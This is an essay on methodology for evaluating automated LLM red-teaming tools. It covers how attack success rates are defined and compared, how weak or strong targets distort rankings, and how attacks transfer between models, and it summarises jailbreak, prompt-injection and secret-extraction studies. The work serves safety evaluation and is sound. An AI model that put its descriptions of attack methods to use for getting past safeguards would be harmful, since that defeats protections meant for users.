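# Choosing baselines and targets when evaluating automated LLM red-teaming tools

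## What an attack success rate measures

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as a request for help with a weapon or a fraud. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway. Red teaming means searching for jailbreaks and other weaknesses before an attacker finds them. People once did this entirely by hand, but automated tools now do much of it. They generate adversarial prompts, send them to a model and score the answers. Each run usually produces a percentage called the attack success rate (ASR). People cite it to show that one attack method beats another, that one model is safer than another, or that a fix worked.

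### The parts of a run

A red-teaming tool might start with a request to write a phishing email, a message that tricks its reader into giving up a password. The target, which is the model or complete system under attack, refuses the original request. The tool rewrites the request, often with the help of a second language model (the attacker model), and sends the new version. A judge, which may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model, then determines whether the target's answer counts as a success. If it doesn't, the tool may try again until it succeeds or uses up its attempt budget, the number of target answers it may obtain for each request.

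The judge compares the target's answer with the original request, however the tool has rewritten it. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) define the task as a search for a prompt P such that JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True, where P can be any text, LLM(P) is the target's answer, and G is the harmful goal, which stays fixed.

"Target" has to cover the model's name and version, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before the conversation), the settings that control how random the answers are, and any filters around the model. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) warn in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that attacks on a bare model may not work on the product built around it, and that testers who ignore the surrounding parts will probably miss weaknesses there.

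With many requests, the usual rate is the share of them on which the tool succeeded at least once. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the general form for n requests:

ASR = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[ J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ) = 1 for some t ≤ Kᵢ ]

Here qᵢ is the i-th request, yᵢₜ is the target's t-th answer to it, and J is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. Kᵢ is the number of answers the tool obtained for that request, which can be smaller than the budget K because many tools stop at the first success. The bracket equals 1 if J returns 1 for any of those answers. The rate is one-shot when K is 1 and best-of-K when K is larger.

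Some papers divide by the number of prompts instead of the number of requests. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) defines the attack success rate (ASR) as the percentage of test cases, meaning attack prompts, that draw the behaviour out of the target. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) divides the number of jailbroken answers by the total number of inputs. The difference can be large. Suppose a tool sends five prompts for each of four requests, and three of the requests yield one success each. The ASR is 75% if counted by request but 15% if counted by answer.

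### Why 65% against 40% does not settle which tool is better

An attack success rate depends on the tool, target, requests, budget and judge that the evaluator chose. Chao and colleagues ran PAIR, a tool in which an attacker model revises its prompts over several rounds, against two open models, using the same 100 requests and the same judge. PAIR succeeded on 69% of the requests against Vicuna and on none of them against Llama 2, so its success rate can't be stated without naming the target. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate is likewise not a property of the target model, since changing the procedure, the scoring rule or the sampling changes the rate without changing the model.

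*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical team that runs its new jailbreak method and an older rival on the same system and gets attack success rates of 65% and 40%. The new method's attacks indisputably passed the judge more often in those two runs. Calling the new method better adds an inferential claim, that the gap would persist on requests the team never tried, and an evaluative claim, that what the team counted is what "better" ought to mean.

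Chouldechova and colleagues use the analogy of a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. Whether the new treatment is better depends on how well the trial's patients represent future patients, as well as on side effects and perhaps cost. Nobody would accept a comparison of two-year survival in one group with three-year survival in the other. Chouldechova and colleagues find that such mismatched comparisons are common in red-teaming studies.

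Sampling error is the easier part of the problem to address. If each method faced 20 requests, success rates of 65% and 40% mean 13 and 8 successes, and a rough 95% interval for the difference (treating the two runs as independent samples) is −5 to 55 percentage points. With 100 requests each, it narrows to between 12 and 38. Adding requests narrows the interval but doesn't make two runs comparable if they counted different things.

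### Estimates and the quantities behind them

Chouldechova and colleagues, all of them at Microsoft, take their remedy from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things that no instrument reads directly, democracy for instance. They separate an estimate from its estimand, the quantity it is meant to estimate. The ASR from a run is an estimate. The estimand is a probability, which for a single attempt at each request looks like this:

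α = Pr[ s(L(τ(P)); P) = 1 ], with P drawn from D

P is a harmful request, τ is the tool's rewriting of it, L is the target, and s is the true criterion of success. D is the population of requests the claim is about.

To say which probability they mean, researchers have to write down what Chouldechova and colleagues call a probabilistic threat model. In security work, a threat model states what attackers want, what they know, what they can access and what resources they have. The probabilistic version has three components. The success criterion s defines exactly which answers count as undesirable. The distribution D defines which harmful goals the claim covers and in what proportions. The conditions define the attacker's resources and constraints, such as whether the tool may develop its attack on the target itself or only on another model. In a real run, researchers can't use s or D directly,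 so they use a judge to approximate s and a finite list of requests to approximate D.

Two requirements follow. If both are met, that is sufficient for a meaningful comparison of rates.

Conceptual coherence requires that comparing the estimands, the quantities the success rates are meant to estimate, bears on the claim. Two results labeled "Top-1 ASR" may not meet this requirement, because the label has more than one meaning. Chouldechova and colleagues report that one research group uses it for the share of requests on which at least one attack variant succeeds, while GPTFuzzer's developers compute a rate for each prompt template and report the highest. If three templates each work on a different third of the requests, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 33%. A similar mismatch arises when one run allows a single answer per request and the other counts any success among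 hundreds. A precise definition is also not enough, since defining an undesirable answer as any answer containing the word "hibiscus" would be exact but have nothing to do with safety.

Measurement validity is how well the rate from a run reflects the estimand. It suffers if the request list doesn't represent D. For example, one published set used ten prompts to represent political activities that OpenAI's usage policy forbids. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the prompts against the policy and found that complying would clearly violate it in one case, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. The judge can also make mistakes, and if it errs more often on one target's answers than on another's, two equally safe targets will get different rates.

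D is the hardest component to supply. A drug trial draws on a real population of patients, but nobody has a census of harmful requests, and benchmark authors mostly write or collect their own. Chouldechova and colleagues name one population that would give a rate a clear meaning: the harmful requests that users actually send to a deployed system. A rate measured on those requests would describe ordinary misuse well but would be much less informative about a determined attacker, who keeps only the wordings that work. For many security questions, the choice of D therefore remains a judgement call, but under the framework, evaluators write that choice down so that others can dispute it.

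### Ranking tools, ranking targets, tracking one system

What a run must hold fixed depends on what the rate is for.

To rank tools, evaluators vary the tool and hold constant the target (including its version, settings and safeguards), the requests, the attempt budget, the judge and the attacker's level of access. Nguyen and colleagues point out that tools can get the same number of answers from the target but use different amounts of computation, because some also call auxiliary models or calculate gradients.

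To rank targets, evaluators vary the target and keep everything else the same. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight systems on 264 requests, first unmodified and then under attack, and scored both with one safety standard. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) ranks frontier models by what an attacker would pay to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI estimated this price by running one attack toolkit against four models. For Grok 4.5, an attack that worked across every domain tested was priced at $58. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no such jailbreak and put the price above $14,000.

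Running "the same tool" on several targets can mean two things. An evaluator can send every target identical prompts, or run an adaptive tool afresh on each target, which keeps the procedure constant but changes the prompts. These designs measure different things. Chao and colleagues note that reusing prompts found on an undefended model against a defended one gives only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate.

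A tool that ranks first among red-teaming tools may also be useless for ranking target models. Kaur illustrates this with a hypothetical tool that breaks unsafe models 90% of the time and safe ones 10% of the time. Its failure against a new model is nine times as likely if that model is safe as if it is unsafe. A second tool that breaks both kinds 90% of the time has the same ASR against unsafe models and is at least as good for finding weaknesses. But its failure against the new model gives no information about whether that model is safe, because failure is equally likely either way.

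To track one system over time, evaluators keep the tool, requests, budget and judge fixed and let only the system change. FAR.AI observes that developers have mostly described their safeguards by comparing a model with its predecessor, which shows whether the model has improved but not how it compares with competitors. A falling success rate on an old attack may also reflect little more than a patch for that attack. Chao and colleagues found that a popular hand-written jailbreak worked on 90% of requests against Vicuna but on none against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they thought it likely that OpenAI had patched that particular template. The success rate also stops measuring the same thing if the test requests end up in the next version's training data.

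### When no rate is needed

Many red teamers don't aim to measure anything. Microsoft's AI red team had examined more than 100 products by October 2024, and Bullwinkel and colleagues list among the lessons from that work that red teaming is not safety benchmarking. A red team can look for harms that nobody has defined yet, which benchmarks don't measure. In one operation, the team built a proof of concept to show that a language model could be used to automate voice scams. A percentage would have added nothing to that finding. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that such work, which they call an "existence proof", doesn't need a rate, and they direct their argument at people who compare rates.

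The reply holds for any claim of the form "this system can do X". Kaur calculates that if a testing procedure produces a false alarm with probability ε, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the system is capable of the behaviour by 1/ε, or by 100 if ε is 1%. When the behaviour is rare, a run with no failures barely changes those odds, because a capable system would probably also have produced none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions more generally that a red team's failure to find risks does not imply that the risks are low.

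One jailbreak proves that a target can fail, but not that it fails often. Kaur compares two hypotheses about a target, that it produces harmful output on 1% of prompts or on 0.5%, and tests them with 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench request set. The first rate would produce about five failures on average, and the second between two and three. A run with exactly one failure therefore favours the lower rate by nearly seven to one, and a run with none favours it by about fourteen to one. If the rates are ten times lower, 0.1% and 0.05%, a single failure favours the higher rate, but only by about three to two. So a jailbreak that proves failure is possible can also be evidence that failure is uncommon. Nguyen and colleagues note that it also doesn't show how consistently the attack works across requests and models. Anyone who publishes a percentage for a tool, or says that one model is harder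 to break than another, is making a claim about frequency, which a single jailbreak is not enough to support.

### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

In 2024, two groups tried to solve the comparison problem with common test beds. Mazeika and colleagues, who built HarmBench, surveyed earlier papers on automated red teaming and found at least nine different evaluation set-ups, with few methods in common between papers. They also found that the length of the target's answer, which earlier papers had not standardised, could by itself change the ASR by up to 30% when the judge only searched for set phrases. HarmBench fixed that length at 512 tokens (word fragments). It supplied 510 requests, 100 for development and 410 for testing, and a classifier trained to act as judge. The group ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences, and found that no attack worked on every model and no model withstood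 every attack.

JailbreakBench followed within months. Chao and colleagues assembled 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, and chose a judge by checking six candidates against human labels. They also set up a public leaderboard where each entry states its threat model, and published the attack prompts because many earlier results had been impossible to check without them.

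Each project made its own results easier to compare, but results from one are still hard to compare with results from the other. Both tested GCG, a method that uses a model's internal gradients to build its attack, on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Mazeika and colleagues report a success rate of 31.8%, and Chao and colleagues report 3%. The second group attributes its generally lower GCG figures mainly to harder requests and a more conservative judge. Its tests also used shorter answers, 150 tokens by default.

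Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that a standard set-up is not enough to make success rates comparable, because a shared judge can still make more errors on some targets and tools than on others. The procedure also does not always have to be identical. Comparing the risk of toxic speech in English and in French, for example, requires one definition and two different tests. In October 2026, Maple and colleagues still found success rates hard to compare across benchmarks. They list differences in the requests, attacks, scoring rules and systems tested, among others.

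## How weak and strong targets change the result

Very weak and very strong targets can't be used to rank red-teaming tools, because the scores reflect the target rather than the tool. Good and bad tools alike succeed nearly every time against a model that complies with almost anything (a ceiling effect), and they all fail against a model that refuses almost everything (a floor effect).

### Floor and ceiling effects

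If one tool always has twice the odds of success of another, the gap between their success rates is smaller when the target is very strong or very weak. Against a middling target, the rates could be 50% and 33%. Against a very strong target they could be 1% and 0.5%, and against a very weak one 99% and 98%. By the usual sample-size formula, an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level needs about 130 requests per tool on the middling target, 4,700 on the strong one and 2,400 on the weak one. HarmBench and JailbreakBench are both far too small for the strong and weak targets.

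In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the document of test results that accompanies the model, Anthropic says it retired the Agent Red Teaming benchmark because its models had scored at or near the best possible result for several releases, "leaving little signal" to tell them apart. The replacement uses 1,130 prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads while working, such as a web page or an email. A single attempt succeeds 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.2% against Opus 5, so the rates are still close to zero. Within 15 attempts, they rise to 5.5% and 2.0%. The ratio between the two models hardly changes, but the gap grows from 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points. An evaluator needs far fewer test cases to detect the larger gap, though each case can require 15 attempts.

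### Averages over weak and strong targets

Many papers report a tool's average over several targets, and that average depends on how many of them are weak. In an invented example, tool A succeeds on 90% of requests against weak targets and 5% against strong ones, while tool B succeeds on 70% and 20%. A leads by 73% to 60% with four weak targets and one strong one, but B leads by 30% to 22% with one weak target and four strong ones.

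If w is the share of weak targets in the panel, the averages are:

A = 90w + 5(1 − w)

B = 70w + 20(1 − w)

The two tools' averages are equal when w, the share of weak targets, is 3/7, or about 43%. A scores higher on any panel with a larger share of weak targets, and B scores higher on any panel with a smaller share. Both averages are correct, but neither shows that A is better against weak targets and B against strong ones, which someone testing a hardened product needs to know. If A were better against both kinds, changing the panel could change the margin but not the order.

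Published results contain reversals like this. Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRed*, compared sets of attack prompts from several existing methods on eight models. These are the success rates of four methods on four of the models:

| Method | DeepSeek Chat V2 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen1.5-110B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeChameleon | 86.95% | 11.46% | 3.50% | 28.05% |
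| ReNeLLM | 81.25% | 74.91% | 9.65% | 27.95% |
| Jailbroken | 43.85% | 30.48% | 2.70% | 31.55% |
| GPTFuzzer | 32.36% | 5.51% | 0.62% | 49.95% |

The ranking of attack methods changes with the target model. CodeChameleon's success rate is about twice Jailbroken's on DeepSeek but well under half of it on GPT-4o. GPTFuzzer ranks last on three of the models but first on Qwen1.5-110B. ReNeLLM, the best method on GPT-4o, ranks narrowly last on Qwen1.5-110B. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three of the four methods have very low success rates, within three points of each other.

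A single target can change which tool has the higher average. Over all eight models, CodeChameleon averages 21% and GPTFuzzer 18%. Without DeepSeek, CodeChameleon averages 12% and GPTFuzzer 16%. The prompts came from ready-made sets, so some of the variation between models may reflect how well a given wording suits a given model. A tool that adapted its prompts to each target might vary less.

### One attacker against four targets

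*ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, September 2026) directly tests how much the target matters. ACEA is an arena in which an automated attacker and a defence compete over a shared target, a chatbot holding invented secrets such as account numbers and override codes. A language model writes each attack, the defence may block it or filter the reply, and a judge decides whether the attacker achieved its declared objective. Each match lasts thirty rounds, and the attacker gets hints drawn from earlier rounds.

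Shen and colleagues used one attacker and four defences. Two of the defences were versions of a three-stage classifier, and two were versions of a minimal filter that asks a model one yes-or-no question. Each design ran once on a large model and once on a small one. The table gives the share of rounds the attacker won:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemma 3 27B | Ministral 3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
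| Three-stage, large model | 0.000 | 0.033 | not run | 0.000 |
| Three-stage, small model | 0.000 | 0.000 | not run | 0.000 |
| Minimal, large model | 0.044 | 0.000 | not run | 0.633 |
| Minimal, small model | 0.133 | 0.000 | 0.033 | 0.700 |

With the weakest defence in place, the attacker won no rounds against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 21 of 30 against Ministral 3B. All four defences look equally good on Gemini, but on Ministral the three-stage classifier stops every attack and the minimal filter stops relatively few. A strong target can therefore make an ineffective defence look perfect. In one 30-round run, a minimal defence blocked nothing and still had a 100% defence rate, because the target refused every attack on its own. Shen and colleagues conclude that measuring a defence's contribution requires a permissive target.

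Shen and colleagues also tried to weaken GPT-4o by changing its preset, an instruction that controls how easily the chatbot gives way to social engineering. At the most permissive setting, the attacker won 10.0% of the rounds, compared with 13.3% before the change. They took this as evidence that no platform setting can substitute for using a different model.

The attacker was in a different state for the GPT-4o column than for the other three, so comparing GPT-4o with Ministral mixes a change of target with a change of attacker. Comparing Gemini with Ministral avoids this problem because both faced the attacker in the same state, and the preset test avoids it by staying within the GPT-4o column. Single runs are also noisy. Three repeats of the weakest defence on GPT-4o gave 0.200, 0.000 and 0.200. That spread is far too small to explain a jump from 0 to 0.700, but it matters for the preset.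 The permissive setting got one run with three successes, and a setting that had raised the rate to 20% would still produce three or fewer about one time in eight. The preset clearly didn't make GPT-4o as weak a target as Ministral, but the test could have missed a modest effect.

### What makes a target weak or strong

Two versions of a model with the same name can differ a great deal in how well they resist attacks. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, put a secret key in each model's system prompt, told the model to keep it confidential, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it with 16 kinds of attack. The older of two dated versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the key in 4.63% of attempts, and the newer one leaked it in 16.11%. A newer model family can also be a weaker target. Llama 2 7B leaked the key in 6% of attempts, and the more recent Llama 3.1 8B leaked it in 21%.

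For open models, the result also depends on which file the evaluator downloads. Many people run these models with weights stored at reduced precision (quantisation) to save memory. CodeLlama 7B leaked in 18% of attempts at full precision and 70% with 2-bit weights. With 4-bit weights, the version from the distributor Ollama leaked in 15% and the one from TheBloke in 58%. Llama 2 7B from Ollama, however, leaked less at 2 bits than at full precision, so a fixed adjustment can't correct for quantisation.

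System prompts can change the success rate just as much. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, gave one small model, Gemma 3 4B, 100 different system prompts and tested each version on the same attacks. The attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80%. They chose this model because its ordinary success rate was closest to the median of 79 models, so the rate had room to rise or fall. In the ACEA experiment, GPT-4o's rate started near zero and only one alternative preset was tested, which may be why the two studies appear to disagree. Helm and colleagues' main judge looked for refusal phrases, so some of the range could come from system prompts that only changed how Gemma worded its refusals.

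The system prompts that companies deploy also affect results. Anthropic simulated long conversations about suicide and self-harm and measured how often the model behaved appropriately throughout. Claude Opus 5 did so in 69% of conversations through the API with no system prompt, and in 90% with the system prompt that Anthropic uses in its app. Each figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

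Evidence on decoding settings is mixed. The most studied is temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) ran four attacks on five open models and found that raising the target's temperature from 0 to 1 changed the success rate by at most 18 points. The direction of the change varied, but the ranking of the attacks stayed the same. They conclude that evaluators don't need to report the target's temperature. But 18 points is larger than the gap between the tools in either version of the invented example above, so the advice is safe only if every tool in a comparison is tested with the target at the same temperature.

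Other experiments suggest that temperature matters for some attacks and not for others. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), LAA succeeded 2% of the time at temperature 0 and 20% at temperature 1, while AutoDAN showed a different pattern. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) helps explain how the average can stay flat while individual answers change. As temperature rose from 0 to 1, the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B flipped between refusing and complying rose from 5.1% to 23.6%. Yet across the study's four models, overall compliance with harmful requests was lowest at temperature 1. A success rate based on single attempts might barely reflect such flips, but a tool allowed many attempts can keep trying until the model complies.

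Some models can reason in a hidden "thinking" stage before answering, which users can often turn on or off. *The Cost of Thinking* (August 2025) found that jailbreaks succeeded more often with thinking on in almost every case it tested. Anthropic's 2026 figures for Opus 4.8 are mixed. In a coding environment, prompt injections succeeded in 7.03% of attempts with thinking and 17.44% without. In a web browser, they succeeded in 31.5% of attempts with thinking and 17.8% without. A report on Opus 4.8 that omitted the thinking setting could be off by a factor of about two, and readers couldn't tell in which direction.

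Filters around the model can have a larger effect than anything else in this list. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 in the browser fell from 31.5% to 0.08%. The safeguards also removed differences between models. Attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Claude Sonnet 5 without them, but both rates fell to zero once they were added. Choosing a model based on the results with safeguards may be fine if the safeguards always run and hold up against new attacks.

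Comparisons between companies often mix models without added safeguards and models with them. In its prompt-injection benchmark, Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may have had their own safeguards. This difference probably put Anthropic's models at a disadvantage, but they still performed best.

The result also depends on what the model can do. According to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's February system card for Claude Opus 4.6, prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time in a graphical interface. By the 200th attempt, the success rate in the graphical interface was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. VentureBeat presents this as the same attack in two settings, but in the later Opus 5 tests, Anthropic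 built the attacks for coding, computer use and browsing in different ways. If it also did so for Opus 4.6, part of the gap comes from the attacks rather than the model's tools.

### Why papers still attack Llama 2 and Vicuna

Llama 2 and Vicuna both date from 2023, and researchers are still attacking them. *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons* (2025) used the 7-billion-parameter versions of both, and *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) included Vicuna. In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama 2 and Vicuna alongside the newer Qwen3-8B. They found differences between the three models that depended partly on the judge.

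Other recent papers use newer models that are very small. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested Mistral 7B and a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. Monteuuis and colleagues used three models of about one billion parameters, one of 8 billion and one of 70 billion. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) included four models with one to three billion parameters in its jailbreak tests, after dropping others that timed out or behaved erratically on long prompts. Papers that attack commercial models often use older models too. For example, the ACEA experiments of September 2026 used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These papers are not a random sample, so they can't show how common each practice is.

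The strongest reason to use an open model is access to its weights. GCG and similar attacks require the target's gradients, and studying individual neurons requires access to the model's internals. Commercial services offer neither. Newer open models also come with their weights, so this reason doesn't explain the use of three-year-old models.

Comparability better explains the continued use of older models. Researchers need to compare a new attack with earlier ones, and the published figures for those are often for Llama 2 and Vicuna. *Safety Knowledge Neurons* also reuses the system prompts from an earlier paper on defences, because its experiments showed that changing them affected the results. Another reason is that old open models stay available, while Helm and colleagues note that some of the commercial versions they tested have since disappeared.

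Cost is a good reason to use weaker targets in some experiments but not in others. Nguyen and colleagues adapted their attacks to the models and computing power they had. Diao and colleagues developed their prompts on six small models and trained a separate model to predict which prompts would work, because querying every target for every prompt was slow and expensive. Yet in one experiment, Helm and colleagues made about 1.5 million calls to commercial and open models for roughly $1,000. Sending a fixed list of prompts to many targets can be cheap, but an adaptive tool that makes dozens of calls per request to a frontier model is more expensive.

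Terms of service may also be a factor. A provider can forbid adversarial testing or close an account, but nobody can do that to a model running on a researcher's own machine. Shen and colleagues say their arena is for models under the operator's control, not a third party's service, although GPT-4o was one of their targets.

Results on these models are evidence about current ones only to the extent that someone has checked that the results carry over. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers from leading security and software-engineering conferences and found that 47% generalised from the models they tested to others without enough evidence. They call this the surrogate fallacy and consider it a particular problem when researchers extrapolate from small open models to large commercial ones.

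Old and small models also vary widely in how well they resist attacks, so neither age nor size reliably identifies a weak target. PAIR's results differed greatly between Llama 2 and Vicuna, both old models. Among the very small models in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, 92% of completed tests on Gemma 3 1B ended in a jailbreak, compared with 15% on Qwen3 1.7B.

Old targets are still useful for some claims. One example on Vicuna is enough to prove that changing the judge or the number of attempts can reverse a ranking. An attack that works by altering particular neurons in Llama 2 shows that the mechanism exists in that model. But results on old targets are not enough to show that one tool beats another on today's models, because the order of tools changes between targets even within one generation, as Diao and colleagues' results show. The size of the advantage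 is even less likely to carry over, since both tools may score near zero on the newer target.

Even a little testing on the current model helps. Helm and colleagues predicted the success rates of models they had held out. A method that combined a new model's answers to just five test prompts with data from previously tested models was more accurate than a baseline that used the average for other models from the same company. A researcher with a large experiment on Vicuna and a small budget for commercial models could therefore learn a good deal by running a small part of the experiment on a current commercial model.

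### When the attacker and the target change together

If researchers upgrade their attacker model between testing an old target and a new one, the difference in success rates reflects both the new attacker and the new target. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran into this problem in a study of three Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 faced attacks written by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with its refusals removed. Some months later, Fable 5.1 faced attacks from a newer 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.8, because the first attacker was no longer the strongest available. The harmful requests, the attack settings and the panel of five judges stayed the same.

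Write r(target, attacker) for a success rate. The observed difference between the two Fable models splits into two parts:

r(5.1, new) − r(5, old) = [r(5.1, new) − r(5, new)] + [r(5, new) − r(5, old)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing the target, and the second is the effect of changing the attacker. Both contain r(5, new), the rate for Fable 5 under the newer attacker, which Franco never measured. Franco points this out and says that running Fable 5 again under the newer attacker would separate the two effects.

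Franco gives reasons to think the difference between the attackers doesn't fully explain the gap between the Fable models. The two attackers are similar in size and come from the same family. A stronger attacker should raise success rates fairly evenly across attack methods, but the gap varied greatly from one method to another. A stronger attacker also shouldn't make a target look safer, yet Fable 5.1 did better than Fable 5 on some child-safety tests.

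The argument from evenness is weak. One of the two methods used on all three models relies on a single persuasive rewrite, so its success depends heavily on how well the attacker writes. The other uses feedback from the target to search through many prompts, and this search could compensate for a less skilled attacker. A newer attacker might therefore help one method much more than the other. The model that scored candidate prompts and steered the search also changed. Franco treats the size of the gap as uncertain and defends only its direction.

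A fully crossed design avoids the problem by running every attacker against every target. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) tested more than 600 attacker–target pairs. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A target is therefore weak or strong relative to its attacker, and the measured difference between two targets can depend on which attacker is used. If a weak attacker fails against both, they look equally safe, but a stronger attacker may succeed more often against one than the other.

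Success rates are hard to compare across successive versions of a model because they depend on both the attacker and the target. If an evaluator keeps the same attacker for years, success rates will fall as the targets get stronger, even if real attackers have kept up. If the evaluator instead upgrades the attacker with each release, a higher success rate could come from a weaker target or a better attack. Running each new attacker on the previous target as well as the new one separates these two effects and takes one extra run per release.

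## Attacks developed on one model and tested on another

Researchers often develop an attack on one model and report its success rate on another. That rate depends on how much contact the attack had with the target, and published figures come from three arrangements.

A tool can adapt its attack to the target by using the target's answers to revise its prompts, as PAIR does. Researchers can also replay an attack by taking a prompt that succeeded on one model and sending it unchanged to another. Or they can transfer an attacker by training an attacker model (or a rule for choosing attacks) against one target and then using it against a new one. A transferred attacker can write fresh prompts for the new target, but it was trained only against the old one.

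Adapted attacks measure how well a target withstands someone who can practise on it, while replayed attacks measure its resistance to prompts already in circulation or to an attacker who can't test anything beforehand. A transferred attacker's success rate is mainly evidence about the tool, because it shows whether the training carries over to models the developers haven't tried.

A model can look more resistant to attacks developed on other models than to attacks developed on it. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections, and they test GPT-5.6 on scenarios from a public competition. When they replayed injections that human contestants had written for earlier models, none succeeded. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks and could try them on GPT-5.6 first, the success rate was above zero but below 4%. This comparison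 doesn't isolate the effect of adapting attacks to the target, because the attacker also changed from people to a trained model, and OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

Replay rates also have an unusual denominator. Researchers normally replay only the attacks that worked on the source model, so the rate is conditional on that earlier success. For an attacker who builds an attack on source model S and sends it to target T only if it works, the overall rate is:

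Pr[success on S] × Pr[success on T | success on S]

Suppose a tool succeeds on 10% of requests against a strong source model, and 60% of those attacks also work on T. The tool then has working attacks on T for 6% of requests. If it instead succeeds on 90% of requests against a weak source, and only 10% of those attacks work on T, the figure is 9%. The strong source has the higher replay rate but yields fewer working attacks on T.

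### Replaying 2,679 attacks on 15 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition whose scenarios OpenAI reused. The competition's 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues sampled up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in total. They then sent each sampled attack once to each of the original 13 models and two others, leaving out the image-based scenarios for models that can't read images.

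| Attacks that had beaten | Number | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, also worked on many other models, while those that had beaten Qwen worked mainly on other weak models. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that getting past strong safety training requires exploiting a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, but that simpler tricks are often enough for a weak model.

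The Opus attacks may have transferred widely for other reasons. Contestants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 main scenarios, and those may have been the easiest scenarios for every model. Contestants could also reuse a strategy that had already worked elsewhere, so some attacks on Opus may have succeeded on weaker models first. The sample is also small, at 44 attacks, so the 44% success rate has a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 59%.

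The failure of the Qwen attacks against Opus is harder to explain away. If the attacks were spread evenly over the scenarios, about 100 came from scenarios where Opus could be broken, and almost none of those worked on it. Unreliable attacks can't account for this either. Many attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the model each had originally beaten, but the Qwen attacks succeeded again about as often as those on the Claude and GPT models.

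A tool developed only on weak targets may therefore build up a large collection of attacks that are of little use for testing strong ones. This is an inference, because people rather than tools wrote the competition's attacks. There is some direct evidence that attacks a tool develops on strong targets also work on weaker ones. Wallace and colleagues took attacks from GPT-Red's training and replayed them on GPT models it hadn't trained against, and the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier models.

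The overall replay rate also depends on the mix of source models. About 67 attacks, or 2.5% of the full set, succeeded against Opus 4.5, and at least 22 of those had already beaten it before the replay. The set included 344 attacks from Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 from Opus, so a set with more attacks from robust models would have produced higher rates on nearly every model. The sample that Dziemian and colleagues released publicly is an extreme case because it consists of 95 Qwen attacks that had all failed on every closed model. Replaying it on one of those models should give a rate near zero, however vulnerable the model is to other attacks.

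### Trained attackers on new targets

*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) tests transferred attackers directly. It introduces TRACE, which uses reinforcement learning (training that rewards success) to teach a small model to jailbreak a target over several turns of conversation. The table shows success rates averaged over three sets of requests, with one attempt per request:

| Attacker trained on | Qwen2.5 7B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.1 8B |
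| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No target (untrained) | 43% | 21% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91% | 43% | 41% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 87% | 80% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 51% | 78% |
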